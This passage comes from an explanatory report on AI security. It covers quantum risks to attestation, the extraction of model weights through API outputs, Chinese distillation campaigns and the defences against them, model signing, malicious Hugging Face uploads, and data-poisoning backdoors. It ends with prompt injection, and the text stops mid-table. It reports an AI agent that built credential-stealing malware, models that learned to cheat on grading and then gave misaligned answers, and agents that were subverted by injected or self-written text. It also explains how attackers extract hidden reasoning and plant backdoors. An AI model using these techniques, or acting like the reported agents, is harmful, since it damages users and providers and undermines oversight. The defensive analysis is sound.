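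Two other AI findings have added to the confusion. In July, Claude Mythos Preview made an attack on AES-128, a cipher for data at rest and in transit, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack covers only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and remains impractical, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). Anthropic's papers of 30 November describe a new attack that a future quantum computer could run on the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that this attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

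If Valsorda is right, the consequences differ between the parts of a confidential session:

- An eavesdropper who records prompts today could decrypt them later if the connection used a 256-bit curve alone. A remedy is already widely available. It combines Curve25519 with ML-KEM, so an attacker would have to break both.
- Someone who forged a server's certificate could impersonate it, but only in new connections. Replacing signatures takes longer than replacing key exchange, because one outdated certificate that clients still trust is enough for an attacker.
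- Weights encrypted with AES on a disk would stay secure, unless their key had travelled over a vulnerable connection.

Attestation is probably the hardest part to repair. Intel's specifications for SGX and TDX use P-256 signatures, while AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's GPUs use P-384. An attacker who could derive a P-256 private key from the public one could forge Intel's reports without an interposer or any access to a server. If each key took great effort to break, the obvious target would be the manufacturer's root key, because trust in all the others depends on it. Customers cannot fix this with their own software update, because the chip produces the signature. The NSA warns that such hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that some equipment may need replacing.

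Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and critical systems earlier. Both will still depend on chipmakers for any attestation they use.

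## Copying a model through its answers

Encryption, secure hardware and egress limits keep outsiders away from a model's weights, but every customer receives its answers, and a competitor can use those to build a copy. In parameter extraction, the attacker calculates some of the model's actual weights from its outputs. In functional copying, the attacker builds a different model that behaves like the original, at least on some tasks. The usual method for language models is distillation, in which a developer collects the answers of a "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The student has its own weights, so the developer never obtains the teacher's.

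### The final layer of a commercial model

Before 2024, researchers could extract whole neural networks through their outputs, but only small and simple ones. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that those methods fail on commercial language models, which are far larger and contain components the methods cannot handle. These models also accept only tokens, so an attacker cannot change an input by a tiny amount and watch the effect. The team therefore targeted only the final layer, which they recovered.

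Before its final layer, a language model computes a list of numbers called the hidden vector, *g*. The final layer multiplies *g* by a matrix *W* to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, *z* = *Wg*. Because *g* is much shorter than the list of scores, the scores cannot vary independently. In Meta's LLaMA models, for example, *g* has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

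Suppose a tiny model has three tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, and the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The hidden vector (2, 1) gives the scores (2, 1, 3), and (1, 3) gives (1, 3, 4). Whatever the prompt, the last score is the sum of the other two. Someone who sees only the scores can conclude from this pattern that the hidden vector has two numbers.

With a real model, the attacker sends many random prompts and counts how many of the resulting score lists are independent. Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048. The count rose with each prompt and stopped at about 2,048.

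The same data reveal the final layer up to a linear change. If *G* is any invertible square matrix of the right size, a model with final layer *WG* and hidden vector *G*⁻¹*g* produces exactly the same scores as the original. For instance, doubling every number in *W* and halving every hidden vector leaves the scores unchanged. A customer therefore cannot tell from the scores which version the provider uses.

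Commercial interfaces did not return all the scores. Some returned probabilities for the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, and the team could reconstruct the full list from these two features. With OpenAI's permission, it tested five models:

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
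| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the team to withhold two of them. The team did not extract the layers of the last three models, to keep those weights secure. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One remedy the paper suggests is to forbid customers from using both features in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Providers can also add noise to the scores, but this makes the scores less useful to honest customers.

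The final layer is a small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA model, it has about 262 million (32,000 × 8,192) of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4 percent. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers and no immediate practical consequence of learning this one. Later that year, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) listed other things researchers had recovered from language models, such as prompts and the method for choosing tokens, but the list did not include deeper layers. A company that wants a rival's abilities has much more to gain from distillation.

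### How distillation works

In the original 2015 method, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. Companies that distil a rival's model usually see only its text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore describes today's distillation as a form of synthetic data. A developer might send the teacher a large number of programming problems, save its reasoning and solutions, and train the student to predict that text token by token.

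A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for doing them well. The teacher can write the tasks or grade the student's attempts.

AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when an organisation covertly extracts a model's capabilities on an industrial scale and without authorisation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses the term "adversarial distillation" for any systematic and unauthorised use of a model's outputs to improve another model. A company that systematically distilled a model in open breach of the provider's terms would meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

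### The campaigns against American models

OpenAI has complained of such campaigns since early 2025. In February 2026 it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

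Anthropic's figures of September 2026 are much higher:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

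The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot are calculated as if both companies were active for all three months. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's but covers only two weeks, so its daily rate was more than three times as high. Some of the increase since February may come from better detection rather than more distillation.

Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic has measured. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, then converted the results into training data for the Qwen models. It also used Claude to help build its reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks.

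Anthropic says it identified the companies "with high confidence". In February it said it had compared network addresses, technical details attached to the requests, and the infrastructure behind them. In some cases other providers had seen the same actors. The technical details matched public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to individual DeepSeek researchers. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

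The links to named employees are the strongest of these clues. Switching quickly to a better model is weaker evidence, because any heavy user might do it. Network addresses can mislead, because different companies often use the same intermediaries. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic has not published the underlying logs, and it competes with the companies it accuses, so outsiders have to take much of the attribution on trust.

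OpenAI has given less evidence for its own accusation. At the start of July 2026, it noticed an attempt to extract hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. The number of users had grown to 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it had stopped the campaign. It attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but is not sure that all of the activity was connected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company published no technical evidence for the attribution.

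### Resellers and proxy networks

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies it accuses went through resellers, known as transfer stations. These services open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys, spread their customers' requests across them, and replace any account the provider bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic.

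Many resellers also save their customers' conversations with American models without telling them, and AI companies can buy the transcripts. According to Anthropic, SenseTime trained on conversations it had bought from such vendors. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which suggests to Anthropic that its purpose is to collect training data.

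Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly used their own customers in a similar way. People who thought they were using a Kimi or DeepSeek model sometimes received answers from Claude, and the companies saved some of these exchanges for training. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers could not have known that their data was going to an American company. In one case, requests that DeepSeek forwarded exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

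This practice makes distillation hard to detect because the requests come from real people with real problems, so they look like ordinary use. Only the forwarding and the later training are illicit, and the provider can't see the training.

### The joint advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published their accusation against six Chinese companies as advisory AA26-251A, according to WaterISAC (2026), which shares security information among water utilities. In the joint advisory (2026), the agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say that the Chinese government probably knew of it. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

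The advisory lists the American models that each company allegedly copied, but some entries are hard to reconcile with its dates. It says that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data it had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. The sources it names include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after R1's release in early 2025. They may have contributed to later versions of V3, but the advisory doesn't explain the discrepancy. An error here wouldn't refute the broader accusation, which fits what Anthropic and OpenAI reported from their own systems, but the discrepancy does suggest that readers should be careful with claims about which models were trained on which others' outputs.

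China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026). A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai argues that the United States wants to keep access to frontier AI, and competition around it, in line with its own interests. None of the three companies Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly by the time TechInformed reported on the accusations.

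### Defences and how distillers get around them

**Hidden reasoning.** Before it answers, a reasoning model works through the problem in text, including approaches it abandons and mistakes it corrects. This text is better training data than the final answer, so providers usually show customers a summary and keep the full text encrypted. But the model must be able to read its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, and attackers have repeatedly found ways to make a model reproduce it. Neither the July campaign against OpenAI nor the later research broke the encryption.

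In August 2026 researchers showed that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all vulnerable, and OpenAI added protections. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that these protections did not cover a feature that shortens long conversations, which the security company Xint used to recover hidden reasoning from one of OpenAI's leading models. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint did not train a model on the recovered reasoning, so its work does not show how useful that reasoning would have been.

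A common way to extract a model's hidden reasoning is to change the earlier parts of a conversation that contains it. Anthropic now stops new API accounts from doing this. Distillers can try many techniques against such defences. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the company then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

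**Rate limits.** A provider can cap requests from each account, but distillers can open more accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A cap of 100 a day would have forced it to use about 30,000 accounts, which is expensive but possible for a reseller network. Xiaomi averaged only about 13 requests per account per day, and the users OpenAI observed on 24 and 25 July averaged four prompts each over the two days. A limit low enough to stop activity at these levels would also stop a large share of honest customers.

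**Linking related accounts.** Providers therefore look for signs that many accounts belong to one operation, such as shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and synchronised timing. Anthropic tries to trace the whole network to an organisation before it acts, because banning accounts one by one achieves little. Even a large ban may only delay the operation. When Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second set. Anthropic can also require suspicious users to verify their identity, though criminals have ways around these checks.

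**Detecting extraction patterns.** A single request for a careful data analysis with complete reasoning is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same skill, are probably part of a distillation campaign. Anthropic has trained classifiers to recognise such patterns. They work best on repetitive prompts that a company writes for distillation, and worst on forwarded or resold conversations.

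Filters built to block harmful requests can also hinder copying. Z.AI tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills but gave up when the model's safeguards interfered. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because its employees thought these had weaker safeguards. Since one provider's defence may push a distiller to another provider, the companies have good reason to share information about campaigns, as the advisory recommends.

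**Altered answers.** The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise providers to change their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that a model trained on those answers learns less. If the suspicion is wrong, a paying customer receives a worse answer without knowing it. The agencies' advisory also reports that distillers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so they may notice the changes.

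**Watermarks that survive training.** A provider can make its model slightly prefer certain tokens according to a secret rule. Readers do not notice the preference, but the provider can measure it, and a student model trained on enough of this text may acquire some of the preference. Suppose the rule marks half of all tokens at random, so an unrelated model picks marked tokens 50 percent of the time. Suppose also that the student picks them 50.5 percent of the time. Over *n* independent tokens, chance typically moves this share by 50/√*n* percentage points. With 250,000 tokens that is 0.1 points, so the student's half-point difference is five times as large as expected from chance. If the difference were only 0.1 points, the provider would need 25 times as much text to be equally sure.

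A distiller can weaken the watermark by having another model rewrite the answers, or by mixing in data from elsewhere. A faint trace is also poor evidence of wrongdoing, because people publish many AI answers on the web, where any developer might collect them. A watermark can only show that one model has learned from another after it has happened. Anthropic does not mention watermarks in its September account of its defences.

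### Whether distillation is theft

The press often describes these campaigns as theft, as in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That description is accurate only if the distillers took the provider's property without permission. People who consider the campaigns dangerous also assume that the student gains a lot from the teacher and loses its safeguards. Some of these claims have much more evidence than others.

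There is good evidence that much of the access was unauthorised. Anthropic's terms forbid use from China, and permitted use would not require thousands of false identities. But this is an objection to how the companies gained access, not to distillation. *The Distillation Panic* (bayesiansapien, 2026) summarises an essay in which Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, makes this distinction. Lambert thinks the phrase "distillation attacks" confuses a technique that every AI company uses with jailbreaking, false identities and breaches of contract. He worries that the confusion will lead to laws against American companies that build on Chinese models. The evidence of unauthorised access is also weaker for a company that only bought transcripts someone else had obtained, as SenseTime partly did.

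The claim that providers own their models' answers is doubtful. American providers' terms generally give customers whatever rights exist in the answers, but forbid customers to train competing models on them. A customer who breaks that rule has breached a contract rather than taken property. The hidden reasoning is a better candidate for a trade secret, because providers make a real effort to conceal it. The clearest thefts in these campaigns are of payment cards and API keys, mostly from victims other than AI companies.

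Some critics also consider the complaint hypocritical, because AI companies trained their own models on other people's work without a licence. *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (Willison, 2026) discusses a proposal by the technology analyst Ben Thompson to treat both practices alike. Thompson wants a US law that makes collecting training data fair use and bars terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. Any hypocrisy here would weaken the moral case for a provider's exclusive claim to what its model has learned, but it would not make fraudulent accounts acceptable.

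How much a student gains is the most contested point. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it has not published the scores alongside this claim. Beren, who distils models at the AI company Zyphra, thinks that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big improvements come later, from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check (*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, 2026). He expects that Chinese companies could pay human experts for similar data, but prefer distillation because it is much cheaper.

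Beren's argument applies best to companies that only collect answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, the stage Beren considers decisive, and Alibaba used Claude to develop environments for that stage. Their interest in the data does not show how much it improved their models, because even data of modest value can be worth collecting with stolen cards and keys.

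Companies without access to Claude or GPT could still use the best open-weight models as teachers. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that these models are now strong enough for this, and anyone can use them without an account. According to the newsletter Interconnected, an end to distillation would be a temporary setback for some Chinese companies, and would hurt independent ones more than large technology groups with plenty of their own data. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has called distillation a "fragile" foundation for a model, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that it lets China catch up.

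A fair test would train two identical student models, one on Claude's answers and the other on the same number of answers from an open-weight model, and compare them after the same reinforcement learning. Neither Anthropic nor the US agencies have presented such a comparison for models from the companies they accuse. Distillation probably saved these companies time and money. The advisory's stronger claim, that distillation is the core of their strategy, needs more evidence than the number of exchanges.

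Anthropic's claim that its safeguards do not transfer is largely correct. Its classifiers run on its own servers, so a student model trained on Claude's text does not acquire them. The student could learn to refuse harmful requests from Claude's refusals, but a company that wants useful answers has little reason to keep those in the training data. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help with biological or hacking tasks even when the collected exchanges hardly mention these subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over.

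But a student model without Claude's safeguards may still have others, because its developer can add new ones. The original DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, refused most of Prime Intellect's harmful test prompts, and only the version with altered weights stopped refusing. Anyone can make such changes once the weights are public. For this model at least, releasing the weights did more to remove the safeguards than any distillation that may have gone into it.

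## Verifying the integrity of models, data and software

Altered copies of open-weight models circulate alongside the originals, so anyone who downloads one needs a way to tell which version they have. A file has integrity if it has not changed since an identified party approved it. Its provenance is who made it, how, and from which data and earlier models. Neither makes a model trustworthy, because a developer's signature is still valid if the signed model contains a hidden backdoor.

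CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition, treats every signature as a claim by a named party. The claim may be that a file has a certain hash, came from a certain process, or reached a certain test score. The signature proves who made the claim, but users must decide whether to believe that party.

### Model files that run code

Opening a model file can run a program, even though the weights themselves are only numbers. The usual cause is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which a small interpreter carries out in order. To reassemble the model, these instructions can import and call almost any function on the machine. A malicious file can use this ability to run operating-system commands before the user runs the model.

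The safetensors format avoids this by leaving out instructions. As Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* explains, a file consists of a header of at most 100 MB, which describes the arrays of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loader only has to put the numbers in memory.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9 percent of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3 percent of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. New models seem to be moving away from pickle, but the two figures don't measure the size of the change because the earlier study included repositories of any age. Many developers keep an old pickle file next to the safetensors version.

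People who need a pickle file can use a restricted loader, which permits only approved functions. PyTorch's version would have rejected a model in 15.4 percent of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues sampled, and some libraries switch it off for that reason. The alternative is a scanner that inspects the file without running it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 25 percent of 706 harmless models. Qin and colleagues' scanner also checks how a file uses each function it imports. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of the 959 harmless ones. The malicious models represent attacks that the researchers already knew about, so the scanner may not catch every new attack.

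Safetensors doesn't help if the repository also supplies its own loading code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) counted 36,697 such repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74 percent of the total. Loading software is supposed to ask users before it runs this code, but the safeguard has had flaws. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three flaws that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a milder flaw, in which Transformers saved a repository's code before asking for consent but did not run it.

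### How model signing works

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for signing models of any type and size. With Sigstore, a public signing service, the process goes as follows:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
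2. It puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with a short-lived key tied to the publisher's identity. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
3. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log, where publishers can look for signatures that somebody else made in their name.
4. Before loading the model, the user's software checks that the signature comes from the expected publisher. It then recomputes the hashes and stops if any of them differs from the list.

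Software can check a model's integrity with little delay by hashing it while it downloads. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that this adds less than 0.1 percent to the delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards adds up to 53 percent. But another program on the machine could still change the files after the download, so CoSAI recommends checking them again immediately before loading.

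A signature protects only the files it covers. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers often sign a model's weights but not the accompanying templates and settings, so an attacker can change the model's behaviour without invalidating the signature. Signing and verifying the whole release prevents this.

Quantized models are harder to verify. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine, and usually someone other than the developer does it. The developer's signature does not cover the new file, and a dishonest converter could add a backdoor and sign the result. To rule this out, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, and none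 recorded enough information to do this. The missing details were a bigger obstacle to reproducing the files than any inherent randomness. After working out the compiler setting and conversion recipe for four repositories, the researchers reproduced seven of eight files exactly. An exact match proves only that the conversion was honest, and can't reveal a backdoor in the original weights.

### How widely publishers sign their models

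NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* explains how to verify the company's Granite models. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the signing format, has tested automatic signing with Google's model hub Kaggle.

Very few Hugging Face repositories had signed changes in what appears to be the latest count. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found them in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21 percent. In ordinary software, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59 percent of 5.87 billion changes. The present gap could be much smaller, because one study counts repositories and the other counts individual changes, and the Hugging Face figure is more than three years old.

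Provenance records are also sparse. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that, of 1.92 million Hugging Face models, only 7.1 percent declare their training datasets and 29.6 percent name the model they are based on. Signatures are useful only if someone checks them, and Kliukovkin reports that operators still have to set up this check by hand when they deploy a downloaded model.

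### Two malicious uploads in November 2026

On 24 November 2026 a new Hugging Face account published a model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", apparently a version of Meta's Llama. Its files contained a credential-stealing program instead of model weights, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises research by the security company JFrog. An AI agent had built the model. The program ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and leaked the operator's keys. That day, Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

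A company that accepts only models signed by approved publishers would have rejected this model, because a new account cannot produce their signatures. Comparing hashes would not have caught it, because users received exactly the files that the attacker had uploaded.

A hash comparison would have been more useful against Mir2k, a Hugging Face account that published malicious models. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two came from Mir2k and contained a Windows remote-control program, hidden after the last of the weights in a part of the file that is never read by the software that runs models. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account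 updated the chat template, a script in the file that formats each prompt, on 26 November. The model then began every reply with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program.

A user who had recorded the earlier file's hash would have noticed the update and could have refused it. But the earlier file also contained the program, which only a scanner that looks for data after the weights would have found. Mir2k could have signed both versions, so a valid signature would not have shown that either was safe. An approved list of publishers would have excluded the account, but people who want "uncensored" models like these often have to rely on unknown publishers. The word "victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong, because downloading the file did not by itself infect a computer. Copies from before 26 November lacked the command, and later copies had it but someone still had to run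 it.

### Packages, serving software and firmware

The program that verifies a signature depends on other software, which an attacker may also have changed. AI software is assembled from many packages that other people maintain, and a single compromised package can run code on every machine that installs it. In December 2022, attackers targeted PyTorch through a malicious package called torchtriton, as Guo and Tomlinson recount. JFrog's 2026 report, as summarised by daily.dev, says that the number of malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, rose by 451 percent in 2025, and that they were downloaded more than two million times. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and most AI libraries are published elsewhere. The report also counts 495 malicious AI models on public registries.

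An operator can record the hash of each package version it has reviewed and refuse anything else. NVIDIA recommends this even for the tool that verifies its model signatures. The method stops a package from being substituted after review, but not one that was already malicious and passed review.

Flaws in serving software allow attacks that file checks cannot detect. Researchers used a known flaw to run code inside the serving software vLLM, and an attacker who did the same may be able to change the weights in memory after the files have passed every check. Operators therefore need to install security updates quickly and keep the serving software away from untrusted networks.

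Firmware can bypass many of the operating system's protections. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to its integrity among the most significant for AI data centres. Their draft concentrates on two components:

- The baseboard management controller, through which administrators restart servers and replace firmware, works even when the operating system is down. Known flaws in such controllers include leaked credentials and full remote access.
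- UEFI firmware initialises the hardware and starts the operating system. Malicious code there can survive a reinstallation and even a new hard drive. An attacker could plant it after taking over the management controller, or while renting the whole server.

The second route means a cloud company could hand an infected server to its next customer. Malicious firmware could also interfere with the operating system's hash checks and make an altered model appear genuine. The draft's remedy is a hardware root of trust, a component that cannot be altered and that verifies each piece of software, starting with the firmware, before it runs.

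### Backdoors planted through training data

An attacker who can't alter a finished model may be able to alter its training data. This is called data poisoning, and attackers often use it to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so the developer may approve and sign the poisoned model.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens.

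Models of every size with 250 poisoned documents in their training data wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but the attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, which saw more than 20 times as much clean data. When the team fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

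These results are good evidence that more clean data doesn't necessarily dilute a backdoor. They don't show how easily an attacker could get 250 documents past a developer's filters, and leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Producing gibberish is also fairly harmless, and the team chose it because it is easy to measure. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German.

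Clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting poisoned examples contained no German, and a copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean number lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and everyone else in English. Without the clean lists, even twenty times as many poisoned examples led to German answers at most 4 percent of the time.

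The likely explanation is that the number task and the name Michael always occur together in the poisoned data. The model can't tell which of them goes with German, and it tends to pick the task, which is the more prominent feature. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this as a formula for the share of the trait that the model learns:

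*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's resistance to linking German with the task and with the name. With the paper's values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives 3 percent for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises the result to 76 percent, while adding 100,000 unrelated clean examples still gives 3 percent. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the close match with the experiment does not confirm the explanation.

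The effect also occurred with a more worrying trait. The team used examples in which an assistant cheats on a task's grading, under an instruction that asks only for a passing grade. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7 percent of the time under that instruction, up from 4.3 percent before training. When clean examples made up 80 percent of the data, the rate was 15.7 percent. All the language experiments used small models and fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether the effect occurs in large models or in training from scratch.

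### What screening can detect

Screening works best on poison that is visible in a single document. An automated filter could find the random tokens in Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, but people reading a sample almost certainly would not. If the clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training set contains roughly 155 million documents. A random sample of 10,000 would then have a 1.6 percent chance of including any of the 250 poisoned documents.

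A filter for suspicious content would find nothing in Clarke and colleagues' number lists. Training a test model on the suspect data alone would not expose the problem either, because that model never answers in German. The developer would have to test a model trained on the complete mixture and include the trigger in the test.

Records of where data came from help when inspection fails to detect malicious data. Red Hat recommends restricting who can contribute data, tracking its origin and keeping unchangeable snapshots of each dataset. If a source later turns out to be malicious, the developer can identify the affected models and retrain them without that source's data. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify a source, such as unusual templates, before mixing its data with data from other sources, but they have not tested this.

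Testers may not always need the exact trigger. In the cheating experiment, a similar instruction that didn't mention grading produced misaligned answers 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent in the untrained model. In the German experiment, however, none of the other names the team tried activated the backdoor.

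## Prompt injection and the isolation of AI agents

An attacker who can't tamper with a model's weights or training data may still be able to control the model through the text it reads. In prompt injection, an outsider places text in the model's input, such as an email or web page, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. In jailbreaking, the attacker is the user, who tries to make the model break its developer's rules. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that the harm usually differs too. A jailbreak tends to produce content that is dangerous to the public, while a prompt injection harms the user, for example by making the model delete the user's files or send them to a stranger.

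OpenAI uses the term "prompt injection" more broadly. It calls an attack direct if a user tries to override the instructions of OpenAI or an app's developer, and indirect if the malicious text comes from a third party. Direct attacks are closer to jailbreaks, so their success rates should be reported separately from those of indirect attacks.

### Data and instructions in one stream

Because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, it has no firm boundary between the user's request and the contents of an email it reads. Developers can put markers around the email, but the model has only learned to use those markers, and nothing guarantees that it will.

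An agent also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document. A programmer who asks a coding agent to install a project wants it to follow the installation guide. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can write text that leads it to judge wrongly. An agent's own text can also subvert it. Willison relays a report from OpenAI that this happened to some models in training, through the summaries that agents write when a task becomes too long for their memory.

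The damage a prompt injection can do depends on the agent's authority. An assistant without tools can at worst give its user a false or harmful answer after reading a hostile page. If it can also read the user's mailbox and send messages, the same page could get it to send the user's private emails to an attacker. A defender can try to make the model harder to mislead, or limit what it can do once misled.

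### Filters and training

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, ten designed to stop prompt injection and two mainly to stop jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but their tests used fixed collections of known attacks or general attack programs not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which a program or person proposes a text, sees how the system responds, and revises the text until it works. More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break the defences.

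| Approach | Example | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
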